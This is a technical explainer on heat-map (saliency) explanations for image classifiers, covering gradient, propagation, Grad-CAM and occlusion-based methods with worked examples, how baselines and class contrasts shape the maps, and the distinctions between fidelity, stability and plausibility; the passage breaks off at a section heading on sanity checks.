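# Heat-map explanations of image classifiers: what they show, how stable they are and why people find them convincing

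## What a heat map of a classifier's decision claims to show

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image according to how much they mattered to an image classifier's decision. An image classifier is a model, usually a neural network, that gives an image a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "train", "horse" or "soup bowl". Nobody can read the network itself, because it holds millions of learned numbers with no labels, so researchers draw heat maps to summarise its calculations in a picture that a person can take in at a glance. People who use heat maps disagree about what they are for. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), which compares ten methods, points out that "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" are different questions, and that the usual ways of scoring maps mostly address the first.

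### From pixels to colours

A classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 of them, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. The network transforms these numbers through many layers and outputs one number per class, called the class score. A final step, the softmax, often converts the scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. With invented scores of 5 for "train", 3 for "bus" and 1 for "boat", the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. If the score for "bus" drops from 3 to 1, the probability of "train" rises to 96%, although its own score has not changed. Because a class's probability can rise in this way, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw score when they generated images typical of a class.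 They also used it for their heat maps.

The gradient at each pixel is the rate at which the class score changes when that pixel's value changes very slightly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that raising one pixel value by 0.01 moves the score for "train" from 5.000 to 5.002. The gradient at that pixel is 0.002 divided by 0.01, or 0.2. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass, so there is no need to change the pixels one at a time.

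To explain why a rate of change can measure importance, Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier. Its score, $w^T I + b$, is the sum of each pixel value in the image $I$ times a fixed weight in $w$, plus a constant $b$. The size of a weight therefore shows how much its pixel affects the score. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that function are the gradient at that image. A large gradient marks a pixel where a very small change moves the score a lot.

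An attribution is the number a method gives a pixel or region to represent its importance. Some methods compute attributions from gradients. Others cover parts of the image and record how far the score falls, or compare the image's score with that of a baseline (a reference image, often black or blurred) and divide the difference among the pixels.

Simonyan and colleagues turned attributions into a picture by dropping the minus signs and keeping the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, which leaves one number per pixel. Software then typically rescales these numbers to run from 0 to 1, gives them a colour scale and lays the result over the photograph. Because of this rescaling, red means "highest in this image", so two maps can be equally red even when the attributions behind one are a hundred times larger. Some methods keep the signs and use one colour for evidence for the class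 and another for evidence against it.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of such a heat map. The classifier recognises 20 kinds of object, and it correctly finds a train in one photograph. The heat map is red along the lines beneath the train, where the rails run. In another photograph, the classifier wrongly finds a train. There, the red areas are edges near the bottom that resemble rails, and the blue areas are parts that counted against "train". The researchers suggest that the network may have learned to recognise trains by their rails.

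That reading fits the way such classifiers learn. A training label records only that a train is somewhere in the picture. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) point out in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation* that such labels are not enough to distinguish an object from something that always appears beside it, such as trains from tracks or snowmobiles from snow. They grouped the regions that a heat-map method had picked out for each of 1,000 classes and asked annotators which groups showed the object. For 182 classes, at least one group showed something else.

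### An older use of the name, and a short history

Before anyone applied the term to classifiers, vision researchers used "saliency map" to mean a prediction of where people will look in an image. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) examines networks built to make these predictions, which can be tested against recordings of eye movements. A heat map of a classifier's decision is a claim about the classifier, so eye movements are not evidence for or against it.

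Some papers still mix the two uses. *Beyond saliency* (2017) takes an algorithm designed to imitate human attention and applies it to a classifier's attributions. *There is More to Attention* (2025) scores heat maps by how much they overlap with the places where people looked. A high overlap could equally mean that the classifier relies on what people look at or that the method highlights eye-catching things regardless of what the classifier does.

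The newer use dates from late 2013, when *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, by Zeiler and Fergus, covered parts of an image to see which ones the classifier's output depended on. The gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues followed within weeks. By 2015 researchers were using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels; the train maps above were made this way. Grad-CAM, from 2017, works from a late layer of the network and produces coarse blobs instead of speckle. *RISE* (2018) uses only the network's outputs on randomly masked copies of the image, so it needs no access to the network's internals. The maps have since spread into medical imaging, where *Soft-CAM* (2025) builds them into the classifier and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) tests them on breast MRI scans. They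 are also used on types of network they weren't designed for. *SketchXplain* (2026) uses a version of Grad-CAM for transformers, which split an image into patches and relate each patch to the others. The same method can be applied to vision-language models, which handle images and text together, since it needs only a score and a path back from it to the image.

### Where the evidence lay, and what the classifier made of it

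At best, a heat map shows where in the image the evidence for a class lay, but not how the classifier interpreted that evidence. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, illustrate this with three portraits and a classifier that estimates age. All three heat maps colour the region around the eyes, yet the classifier estimates the ages as 3 to 7, 25 to 32 and over 60. A closer analysis of the network suggested that it had relied on large irises in the child, visible whites and eyebrows in the younger adult, and wrinkles in the oldest face.

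Achtibat and colleagues' other example is a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map is strongest on the head, with its black eye and red stripe, but a viewer cannot tell whether colour or shape mattered. The researchers split the attribution among the network's internal channels and looked up other images in which each channel mattered. The most relevant feature for this decision was the dotted texture of the plumage. A person still had to look at the examples and supply the word "dots", a step the researchers call subjective.

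*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Someone who sees only the husky map will probably find it convincing, but its similarity to the flute map shows that the colours did not explain why the classifier answered "husky".

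The size of the gap depends on what lies in the coloured region. If the region covers a small printed caption, the location is almost enough to identify what the classifier used, because there is little else in that spot. If it covers an animal's flank, the classifier may have used the coat's colour, its texture, the animal's outline or some mixture. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) describes a network that classified an ox as a dalmatian. A heat map could have highlighted the animal's hide, but it took a separate test for the concept "spotted" to show that spots supplied more than half of the class score.

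A map with one number per pixel also assumes that different parts of the image contribute independently to the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this the linearity assumption, without endorsing it, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language processing whose argument also applies to images. If a classifier answers "train" only when rails and a locomotive appear together, neither has a separate contribution, but the map still has to split the contribution between them.

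### Fidelity, stability and plausibility

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well the map reflects what the classifier actually used. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the map should mark every region that substantially influences the output, and no other region. In a well-known example, *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) applied LRP to an older type of classifier, built on image statistics called Fisher vectors. For a photograph of a horse, almost all of the attribution fell on a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner. The map looked absurd but was faithful, because the tag went with horse pictures in this collection and the classifier based its decision largely on it.

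Researchers cannot check a heat map's fidelity directly, because they have no known correct map to compare it with. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows a photo of a dog beside a copy of his book. A network labels the photo "greyhound" with a probability of 35%, but Grad-CAM colours only the area of the book. Readers cannot tell from the picture alone whether the method failed or the network really used the book. Researchers therefore test fidelity indirectly. *Soft-CAM* covers the most strongly coloured patches one after another and records how quickly the classifier's confidence drops.

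Stability is how little the map changes when the image changes slightly but the decision stays the same. If faint noise on the horse photograph leaves the answer at "horse" but moves the colour from the tag to a fence, the map is unstable, or fragile. Stability depends on the classifier as well as the method used to make the map, which is the thesis of *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026).

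Plausibility is how well the map matches what a person would point to. A map that colours the horse's head and legs is plausible whether or not the classifier used them. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing maps with regions people have marked, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes.

Researchers disagree about how much weight plausibility deserves. *There is More to Attention* argues that it should take precedence over other criteria because the maps are meant for people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing fidelity, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation by eye would already understand the model and not need one. Their argument is the better one for anyone who wants to learn about the classifier. The map of the copyright tag would score close to zero for plausibility, yet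 it exposed a fault that a plausible map would have hidden. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) took a similar position, but it also claimed that a heat map "always represents the classifier's view", which is true only of a faithful map.

A map can have any of these properties and lack the other two. Three invented cases, all with the horse photograph, make this concrete.

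- **Fidelity alone.** A classifier relies on the copyright tag when a picture is brighter than some threshold and on the fence when it is darker, with the same score either way. The photograph sits just above the threshold. Darken it a little and a faithful map must jump from the tag to the fence. Neither is what a person would point to.
- **Stability alone.** A broken program colours the top-right corner of every image. Noise never shifts the colour, and there is nothing in that corner except sky.
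- **Plausibility alone.** A program ignores the classifier, finds the horse and colours one part of it at random: the head on one run, a leg after a speck of noise. Each map looks sensible, and the classifier was using the tag all along.

Jacovi and Goldberg find an assumption in the literature that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning. Under this assumption, an unstable map must be unfaithful. Instability is usually a fair reason to suspect a map, but the assumption fails when the classifier itself switches cues, as in the brightness threshold case.

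In real classifiers, these properties also do not always improve together. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studies explanation-guided learning, in which training rewards a classifier for the right sort of explanation as well as the right answer. In its controlled tests, a classifier whose maps became more plausible did not necessarily rely less on a misleading cue, and fidelity improved less reliably than plausibility.

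### Three meanings of "local"

The literature calls heat maps "local explanations", and the word covers three different limits.

Calling a heat map a "local" explanation can mean that it concerns one image, and "one-image explanation" is a clearer name for this. A map that marks the rails in red in one photograph of a train doesn't show whether the classifier needs rails to recognise trains in general. Answering that question requires many photographs.

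It can also mean that the map covers only very small changes in pixel values. A gradient map has this limit because the gradient describes how such changes would affect the score, but not how large ones would, such as removing the rails. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. A map made by covering patches with grey still concerns one image, but it doesn't have this second limit, since a grey patch is a large change.

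Finally, "local" can refer to small parts of the picture. An ear, a leg or a patch of fur is a local feature. Colour, background, overall shape and the arrangement of parts are general features, which belong to the whole image or to many images of a class. Alqaraawi and colleagues argue that heat maps do not usually highlight properties such as contrast or lighting, because these are not located in particular pixels. The distinction between local and general is not sharp, since they counted an animal's outline among the features a map could highlight and trees in the background among the general ones.

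A change in overall brightness shows how the second and third meanings differ. If every pixel value increases by the same very small amount, the class score changes at a rate equal to the sum of all the pixel gradients. This sum describes a tiny neighbourhood of pixel values, but it also describes a property of the whole image. It cannot be recovered from a map that drops the minus signs, because pixels with gradients of +0.2 and −0.2 get the same colour even though their effects cancel when the whole image brightens uniformly.

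## Choosing a method and computing the map

Anyone with a trained classifier and a photograph can make half a dozen heat maps in a few seconds, and the maps will often disagree. *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) sorts the methods for explaining an existing classifier into three families. Some send information from the class score backwards through the network to the pixels. Others combine the grids of numbers that a late layer produces. The rest cover parts of the image and run the classifier again.

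### Sending the score back to the pixels

The plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues takes one run of the classifier and one backward pass. For class $c$ and the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, it is

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

where $k$ runs over red, green and blue. They did this for ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image and averaged the results. The typical map is speckled. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, observe that maps built only from gradients at the pixels mark the boundaries of objects more than their interiors. In Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, the gradient maps for a bowl of ramen and an octopus look like the blotches people see after glancing at the sun.

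Guided backpropagation changes one step of the backward pass. These networks consist of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes on the total if it is positive or 0 if it is not. Engineers call this last operation a ReLU. In an ordinary backward pass, the gradient gets through a ReLU only if the total was positive on the way forward. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition, that the gradient arriving from the layer above must also be positive:

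$$R_l = R_{l+1} \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_l > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{l+1} > 0]$$

Suppose four units have totals of 2, 3, −1 and −4, and receive gradients of 0.4, −0.5, 1.1 and −0.1 from the layer above. The plain gradient passes on 0.4, −0.5, 0 and 0. Guided backpropagation passes on 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. The older rule of Zeiler and Fergus depends on the sign of the incoming gradient, not the total, so it passes on 0.4, 0, 1.1 and 0. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes guided backpropagation as a combination of the other two rules.

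The added condition requires no extra computation and gives a cleaner picture, which was its main attraction when *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced it. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel now stands out only if some path from it to the output runs entirely through active units and positive steps, so many more pixels end up at exactly 0. The gain can be small. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) compares the two methods on the network ResNet34, and the guided map is only slightly sharper. The guided map is also no longer the gradient of the class score, and the maps for "cat" and "dog" in one photograph can be almost identical.

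Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score itself and divides it up, layer by layer. If unit $j$ holds a share $R_j$ of the score, the simplest rule splits this share among the units below in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between units $i$ and $j$. A unit that contributed 6 out of a total of 10 gets 60% of the share. Contributions can be negative, like those behind the blue areas in the map of the mistaken "train". The simple rule fails when the total in the denominator is close to 0. Software therefore adds a small number to the denominator or treats negative contributions separately, and whoever makes the map has to choose a variant. LRP takes one run and one backward pass.

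### Adding up gradients along a path

A gradient can be 0 even though the pixel helped to produce the score, because the score may have levelled off before it reached its present value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with this by fading the image in from a baseline. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over all the images along the way and multiplies it by how far the pixel has moved:

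$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The baseline is $x'$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The attributions add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. This property, called completeness, also provides a check on the arithmetic. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the right value. If the total is further off, more steps are needed. Each step requires its own gradient, so the method takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as a plain gradient map. The resulting map still has fine grain and noisy outlines.

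Other paths from the baseline to the image, such as switching the pixels on one at a time, also divide the full change in the model's output among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line as the only single path that always gives equal attributions to two interchangeable pixels with equal values. Critics have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) derives uniqueness from other sets of conditions.

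Even if the proofs hold, one can still reject their conditions. For the score $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an image of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the whole score to the first pixel, because that pixel is the smaller one all along the path and so determines the score. The Shapley value, a rule from economics, averages a pixel's effect over every order in which the pixels could be switched on, and gives each pixel one half. Both divisions add up to the full score, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other is "somewhat subjective".

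### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each recording how strongly a learned pattern is present at each location. Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at these grids, usually those of the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) chose that layer in *Grad-CAM* because its patterns are closest to recognisable parts of objects and it still preserves their locations.

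The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and take the raw score for the class.
2. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to every cell of every feature map, and average the gradients within each map. This average is the map's weight.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and set negative totals to 0.
4. Stretch the small grid to the size of the image.

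In symbols, with $A^k$ for feature map $k$ and $Z$ for the number of cells in it,

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In an invented example, one feature map has a 4 in its top-left cell and 0 elsewhere, with a weight of 0.5. Another has a 6 in its bottom-right cell and 0 elsewhere, with a weight of −0.3. The weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −1.8 at the bottom right. Grad-CAM keeps the 2 and sets the −1.8 to 0, so the second pattern does not appear in the heat map, although it lowered the score by almost as much as the first raised it. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those cells probably belong to other classes, and they found that the maps located objects less well without this step. They also describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients to highlight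 regions that count against the class.

For the network VGG-16, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a standard image. Stretching the grid to the size of the image gives Grad-CAM blobs their smooth edges. Averaging also discards information, because a pattern that helps the class in one corner and hurts it in another can get a weight close to 0. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it takes less computation than most other methods. Multiplying the stretched map by a guided-backpropagation map gives Guided Grad-CAM, which shows fine detail inside the blob.

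### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion is the easiest method to describe. Cover a patch $p$, run the classifier again and record the drop:

$$A_p = S_c(I) - S_c(I \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

The procedure then repeats with the patch in a new position. A patch 32 pixels wide, moved 8 pixels at a time over an image of 224 by 224, has 25 positions in each direction, so the classifier runs 625 times. The map is blocky, and a different patch size gives a different map.

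RISE covers many parts of the image at once. According to Gomez and Mouchère, it lays random masks over a coarse grid and gives each position the average drop in the score over the masks that covered it. A standard image took 8,000 runs at a resolution of 7 by 7, and the resulting map is blurry.

LIME first cuts the image into segments, patches of similar colour that often follow the edges of things. It then makes many copies of the image with random segments turned grey, scores them, and fits a simple sum to the scores:

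$$\min_{\phi} \sum_z \pi(z)\Big(S_c(I_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big)^2$$

In copy $I_z$, $z_i$ is 1 if segment $i$ is visible and 0 if it is grey. The factor $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of segment $i$. LIME keeps only a limited number of segments and sets the attributions of the others to 0, so the map looks like a jigsaw with some pieces coloured in. A blank segment may still have had some effect. According to Gomez and Mouchère, LIME's developers used 15,000 runs per image. A related method, SHAP, chooses the weights so that the attributions are Shapley values.

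Methods that use gradients are usually faster, but speed depends as much on the settings as on the type of method. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) timed several methods on ImageNet photographs, averaging over three networks. Grad-CAM took 0.02 seconds per image, SHAP on 50 segments 0.82 and integrated gradients 1.64.

Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as the standard for judging other maps. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM's ranking of regions had a correlation of 0.254 with occlusion's ranking, compared with 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful. But both correlations are low, given that 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Some of the disagreement may be error, but a small invented example shows that methods can disagree even when none of them has made an error.

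### Two pixels and three correct answers

In an invented example, a classifier takes two pixel values and computes the score $S = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. Either pixel at full brightness is enough for the maximum score of 1. The image is (1, 1), with both pixels bright, and the baseline is (0, 0).

The gradient at the image is (0, 0). The two values add up to 2, well above the cap, so changing either one slightly leaves the score at 1.

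Covering the first pixel gives (0, 1), and covering the second gives (1, 0). Both inputs still score 1, so the occlusion map is also (0, 0).

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the images $(\alpha, \alpha)$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The pixel values add up to $2\alpha$, so the score rises until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5. The gradient for each pixel is 1 up to that point and 0 after it, which gives an average of 0.5. Each pixel changes by 1 along the path, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5). They add up to 1, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's.

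| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | How fast the score changes when one pixel changes very slightly |
| Covering one pixel | (0, 0) | How far the score falls when one pixel goes and the other stays |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | Each pixel's share of the rise from the baseline, if both brighten together |
| Covering both as one segment | 1 | How far the score falls when both go |

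Each row is calculated correctly, but people make mistakes when they read one row as if it were another. The zeros don't mean that the classifier ignored these pixels, because without them the score is 0. Nor does 0.5 mean that losing this pixel would halve the score. Photographs contain a lot of redundant evidence like this. If a horse picture had the same copyright tag in two corners, and a classifier relied on the tag, its score might not change when only one copy was covered.

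LIME can give a result close to either answer, depending on how it weights the copies. Suppose the weight $\pi$ is 1 for the untouched image, $w$ for a copy with one pixel covered and $w^2$ for the copy with both covered. If the fit uses all four copies, each pixel's attribution is $w/(1+w)$. With $w = 1$ this is 0.5, the same as integrated gradients. With $w = 0.1$, the copies with more pixels covered have little effect on the fit, and the attribution drops to about 0.09, close to the answer from covering one pixel.

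LRP can produce different heat maps for two networks that compute the same scores. For pixel values of 0 or more, this classifier could be written as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ or as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. In the first network, the only hidden unit outputs 0 for this image, so it passes none of the score back and both pixels receive 0. In the second, the hidden units output 2 and 1 and receive shares of 2 and −1. LRP splits each share evenly between the pixels, so each pixel receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

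Sundararajan and colleagues consider this kind of difference a defect. Training could produce either network by chance, and they argue that chance should not change the explanation. Their argument is convincing if the map is supposed to explain the classifier's answers, but someone who wants to know how a particular network arrived at its score may want the map to show the difference.

### Why one number per pixel is not enough

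Srinivas and Fleuret proved that no heat map can, in general, show both how sensitive the score is and how it divides among the pixels, as they define these two properties.

Their proof concerns networks made of piecewise-linear parts such as ReLUs. The set of possible images divides into regions, and within each region the score is exactly linear, $w^T x + b$, with that region's own $w$ and $b$. The local property, which they call weak dependence, requires the map to depend only on the region's $w$ and $b$, so it is the same for every image in the region. The gradient has this property because it equals $w$ within a region. The other property, a loose form of completeness, requires that one can calculate the score from the map and the image, or calculate its difference from the baseline's score if the baseline and its map are also available.

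The proof is a matter of counting. An image with $D$ pixel values has $D$ weights and one constant in each region, which makes $D + 1$ numbers, while the map has only $D$. Different combinations of weights and constant must therefore share a map. They give different scores, and nobody can tell from the map which score is the right one. The two-pixel classifier illustrates this. Replace its score with $\min(5, 5x_1 + 5x_2)$ and the gradient at (1, 1) is still (0, 0), but the score is now 5 instead of 1. (Strictly, the counting argument also needs a map that varies continuously with the weights and the constant. Contrived codes can pack $D + 1$ numbers into $D$, but nobody could read them as a picture.)

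A method can have both properties in networks without constants, or when the image and the baseline lie in the same region, but Srinivas and Fleuret call these corner cases.

They also show that integrated gradients achieves completeness in a way that can misrepresent how strongly each pixel affects the score near the image being explained. In their example, the score is $x_1 + 3x_2$ while both pixels are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ once both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are (10, 6) for the image (4, 4), (4, 4) for the image (2, 2), and (2.5, 3.5) for the image (1.5, 1.5). All three images lie in the upper region, where the first pixel always has three times the effect of the second. The attributions change because the path from the baseline also crosses the lower region, which contains most of the path for the dimmest image.

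Their remedy is to give the constants attributions too. For a ReLU network, the class score equals the sum of each pixel value times its gradient, plus the sum of each constant times its gradient. This full-gradient decomposition has both properties. For the two-pixel classifier in its first form, the decomposition assigns the whole score to the constant 1, which is correct but hard to draw. To make a picture from the decomposition, which they call FullGrad, they take absolute values, rescale them and add up the maps from all the convolutional layers. The result again has one number per pixel, and they acknowledge that it cannot have both properties either.

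### Which class, and compared with what

A heat map depends on the chosen class as well as the image. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* sorts the questions a map might answer by whether they concern one class alone or contrast it with something else, and by whether the class is fine, such as "sports car", or coarse, such as "car". For one photograph of a sports car, the possible questions include "Why sports car?", "Why sports car and not convertible?", "Why sports car and not other cars?", "Why car?" and "Why car and not truck?".

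The simplest way to compute a contrast between classes A and B is to explain the difference between their scores, $S_A - S_B$, instead of $S_A$ alone. Suppose that the rails in a photograph add 2 to the score for "train" and 2 to the score for "tram", while a smokestack adds 1 to "train" and nothing to "tram". A map for "train" is reddest on the rails. A map of the difference is blank on the rails and red on the smokestack. The first map would mislead someone who wanted to know why the classifier chose "train" over "tram", because the rails add equally to both scores.

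A map can also contrast a class with the others without the reader noticing. A class's probability depends partly on the other classes' scores, so a map computed from it partly reflects how the class compares with them. Grad-CAM uses the raw score, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues used the probability in their image examples, so two maps labelled with the same class may be computed from different quantities.

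Some methods distinguish between classes much better than others. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps* (Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig, 2021) compares methods on a photograph of two dogs. The network gave "English springer" a probability of 99.98% and "Border collie" 0.01%. The gradient maps for both breeds highlighted both dogs about equally. Grad-CAM highlighted the dog on the left for "springer" and both dogs for "collie". The paper's own method blurs the pixels with small gradients, strengthens the others, recomputes the gradient and repeats. It assigned one dog to each breed, but the procedure alters the image until the chosen class dominates, so the final map describes the altered image rather than the original photograph. The paper shows results for only eight photographs.

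A heat map can still be useful for a class the model did not predict. Selvaraju and colleagues showed a visual question-answering network a picture of a fire hydrant and asked what colour it was. The Grad-CAM map for "red" covered the red lower part, and the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap.

In the tests reported in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Iterated Integrated Attributions, which integrates gradients over several layers, came first on all four of the new contrast and group measures. Three of the paper's four authors had also developed that method. On convolutional networks, Grad-CAM was usually second and integrated gradients always last. The paper also concludes from the higher scores on the group measures that group questions are easier to answer faithfully than questions about single classes. But each measure has its own formula, so a higher score on one doesn't show that its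 question is easier.

Other rankings differ. The deletion test covers the highest-ranked parts of an image first and tracks the fall in confidence, and lower scores are better. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, *Rethinking Saliency Maps* reports 14.7 for Grad-CAM and 18.5 for integrated gradients. Prabhakaran and colleagues found the opposite order in a deletion test on ImageNet, with averages over three networks of 0.253 for Grad-CAM and 0.144 for integrated gradients. When they instead added pixels back, starting with the highest-ranked, Grad-CAM did better. A published ranking is therefore a poor reason to choose a method. It is better to decide on the question first and then pick a method suited to answering it.

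### The baseline

Integrated gradients needs a baseline, and so does every method that covers part of the image, because the covered pixels must take some value. In the two-pixel case, a mid-grey baseline of (0.5, 0.5) already has a score of 1. The score therefore doesn't rise between the baseline and the input, and integrated gradients gives attributions of (0, 0) instead of (0.5, 0.5).

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores close to 0 and contains no signal. For object recognition, they use a black image. They say random noise would also work, but black may give cleaner edges. A low score alone is not enough, because an image of a microscope with a carefully designed, barely visible disturbance can score 0 for "elephant", and a map made with that baseline would show traces of the disturbance.

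With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is 0 for any black pixel, so a black locomotive gets no attribution, however much the classifier relied on it. A white baseline causes the same problem for white pixels.

Covering pixels can also add evidence. Rosenzweig and colleagues report that once they had masked more than about 20% of an image, the networks invariably classified it as a piece of a puzzle or something similar. They switched to blurring so as to avoid this, but blurring leaves broad colours in place. When they blurred the pixels that mattered most for "goldfish" and "swimming trunks", those classes became more probable. They suggest that neither class depends on fine detail.

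*Rethinking Saliency Maps* tried black, blur, noise and other replacements in its tests and found that the trends in the methods' performance stayed the same. That is reassuring about averages over thousands of images, but a single map may still depend on the baseline. A practical check for one image is to make the map with at least two baselines and distrust whatever appears with only one.

### Pixels, segments or shapes

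In the two-pixel example, each pixel gets 0 when covered separately, but the two get 1 when covered together as one segment. Srinivas and Fleuret make the same point with a bicycle, which is still easy to identify when any one pixel is missing but much harder when all the pixels of a wheel are. The wheel's importance is therefore not the sum of its pixels' separate importances, and the way the image is divided into units partly determines the result before the classifier runs.

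MorphoSHAP, a method Prabhakaran and colleagues published in September 2026, uses shapes as its units. The program finds connected areas brighter or darker than a given level of grey, fills any holes, and repeats this for every level. This produces a set of nested shapes. Each shape gets one of eight sizes and one of six labels: elongated, circle, triangle, rectangle, polygon or complex. The program then replaces various combinations of shapes with mid-grey, reruns the classifier and estimates a Shapley value for each shape. The output can be a heat map, in which each pixel receives the total for all the shapes that contain it, or a list with entries such as a large elongated structure at +0.41. Because the labels mean the same thing in every image, researchers can average the lists over a whole class, which they can't do with pixel maps.

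In deletion and insertion tests on five image collections, MorphoSHAP had the best result in seven of ten comparisons. It took 0.13 seconds per image. In a user study, 43 participants saw only the parts of an image that a method had highlighted and guessed the object. They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM. But when they saw the explanations side by side and picked the most interpretable, they chose MorphoSHAP 60.1% of the time and Grad-CAM 15.2%. The guessing task measures how much of the object a map reveals, not how well people understand the classifier.

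Covering a circular shape removes its colour and texture along with its roundness, so a high value for a shape labelled "circle" doesn't show that the roundness mattered. Prabhakaran and colleagues warn that the method may work less well when a classifier relies mainly on fine texture.

### Layer, sign and colour

Grad-CAM can be computed at different layers, so a map cannot be reproduced unless its layer is reported. Selvaraju and colleagues found that in a ResNet the map changes little between most neighbouring layers, but more where the network shrinks its grids. Maps from layers closer to the input are also worse at telling classes apart.

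Dropping the minus signs can hide a finding. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions had positive attributions and the interiors had negative ones, so they concluded that the network concentrates on the boundary. With absolute values, each lesion would have been a single bright spot. But keeping the signs does not always help. FullGrad did better with signs when Srinivas and Fleuret removed pixels from handwritten digits to turn an 8 into a 3, but it did better without them in their covering tests on photographs.

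The last step is choosing a colour scale, and a poor choice can make a carefully computed map misleading. If one pixel in a hypothetical map has an attribution of 50 and no other pixel exceeds 5, rescaling to a range from 0 to 1 puts every other pixel at or below 0.1, and the map looks empty except for a dot. Capping the scale at 5 fills the map with colour, though the attributions are the same. The colour that marks evidence for a class also varies. In the first figure of Selvaraju and colleagues' Grad-CAM paper, it is red in the Grad-CAM maps but blue in the occlusion maps beside them.

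## Checking that the map depends on the classifier

A heat map can look convincing even when the classifier had little influence on it. Researchers check for this indirectly, and their checks differ in how much work they take and how clear an answer they give. It makes sense to start by randomising the network's weights, because this needs no new training and can rule out a method at once. The next step is to test the method on a network that cannot use part of the image, then to remove pixels from real photographs, and finally to compare the map with regions that experts have marked. These checks all test whether the map depends on the classifier, not whether it stays similar when the image changes slightly.

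### Randomising the weights and shuffling the labels

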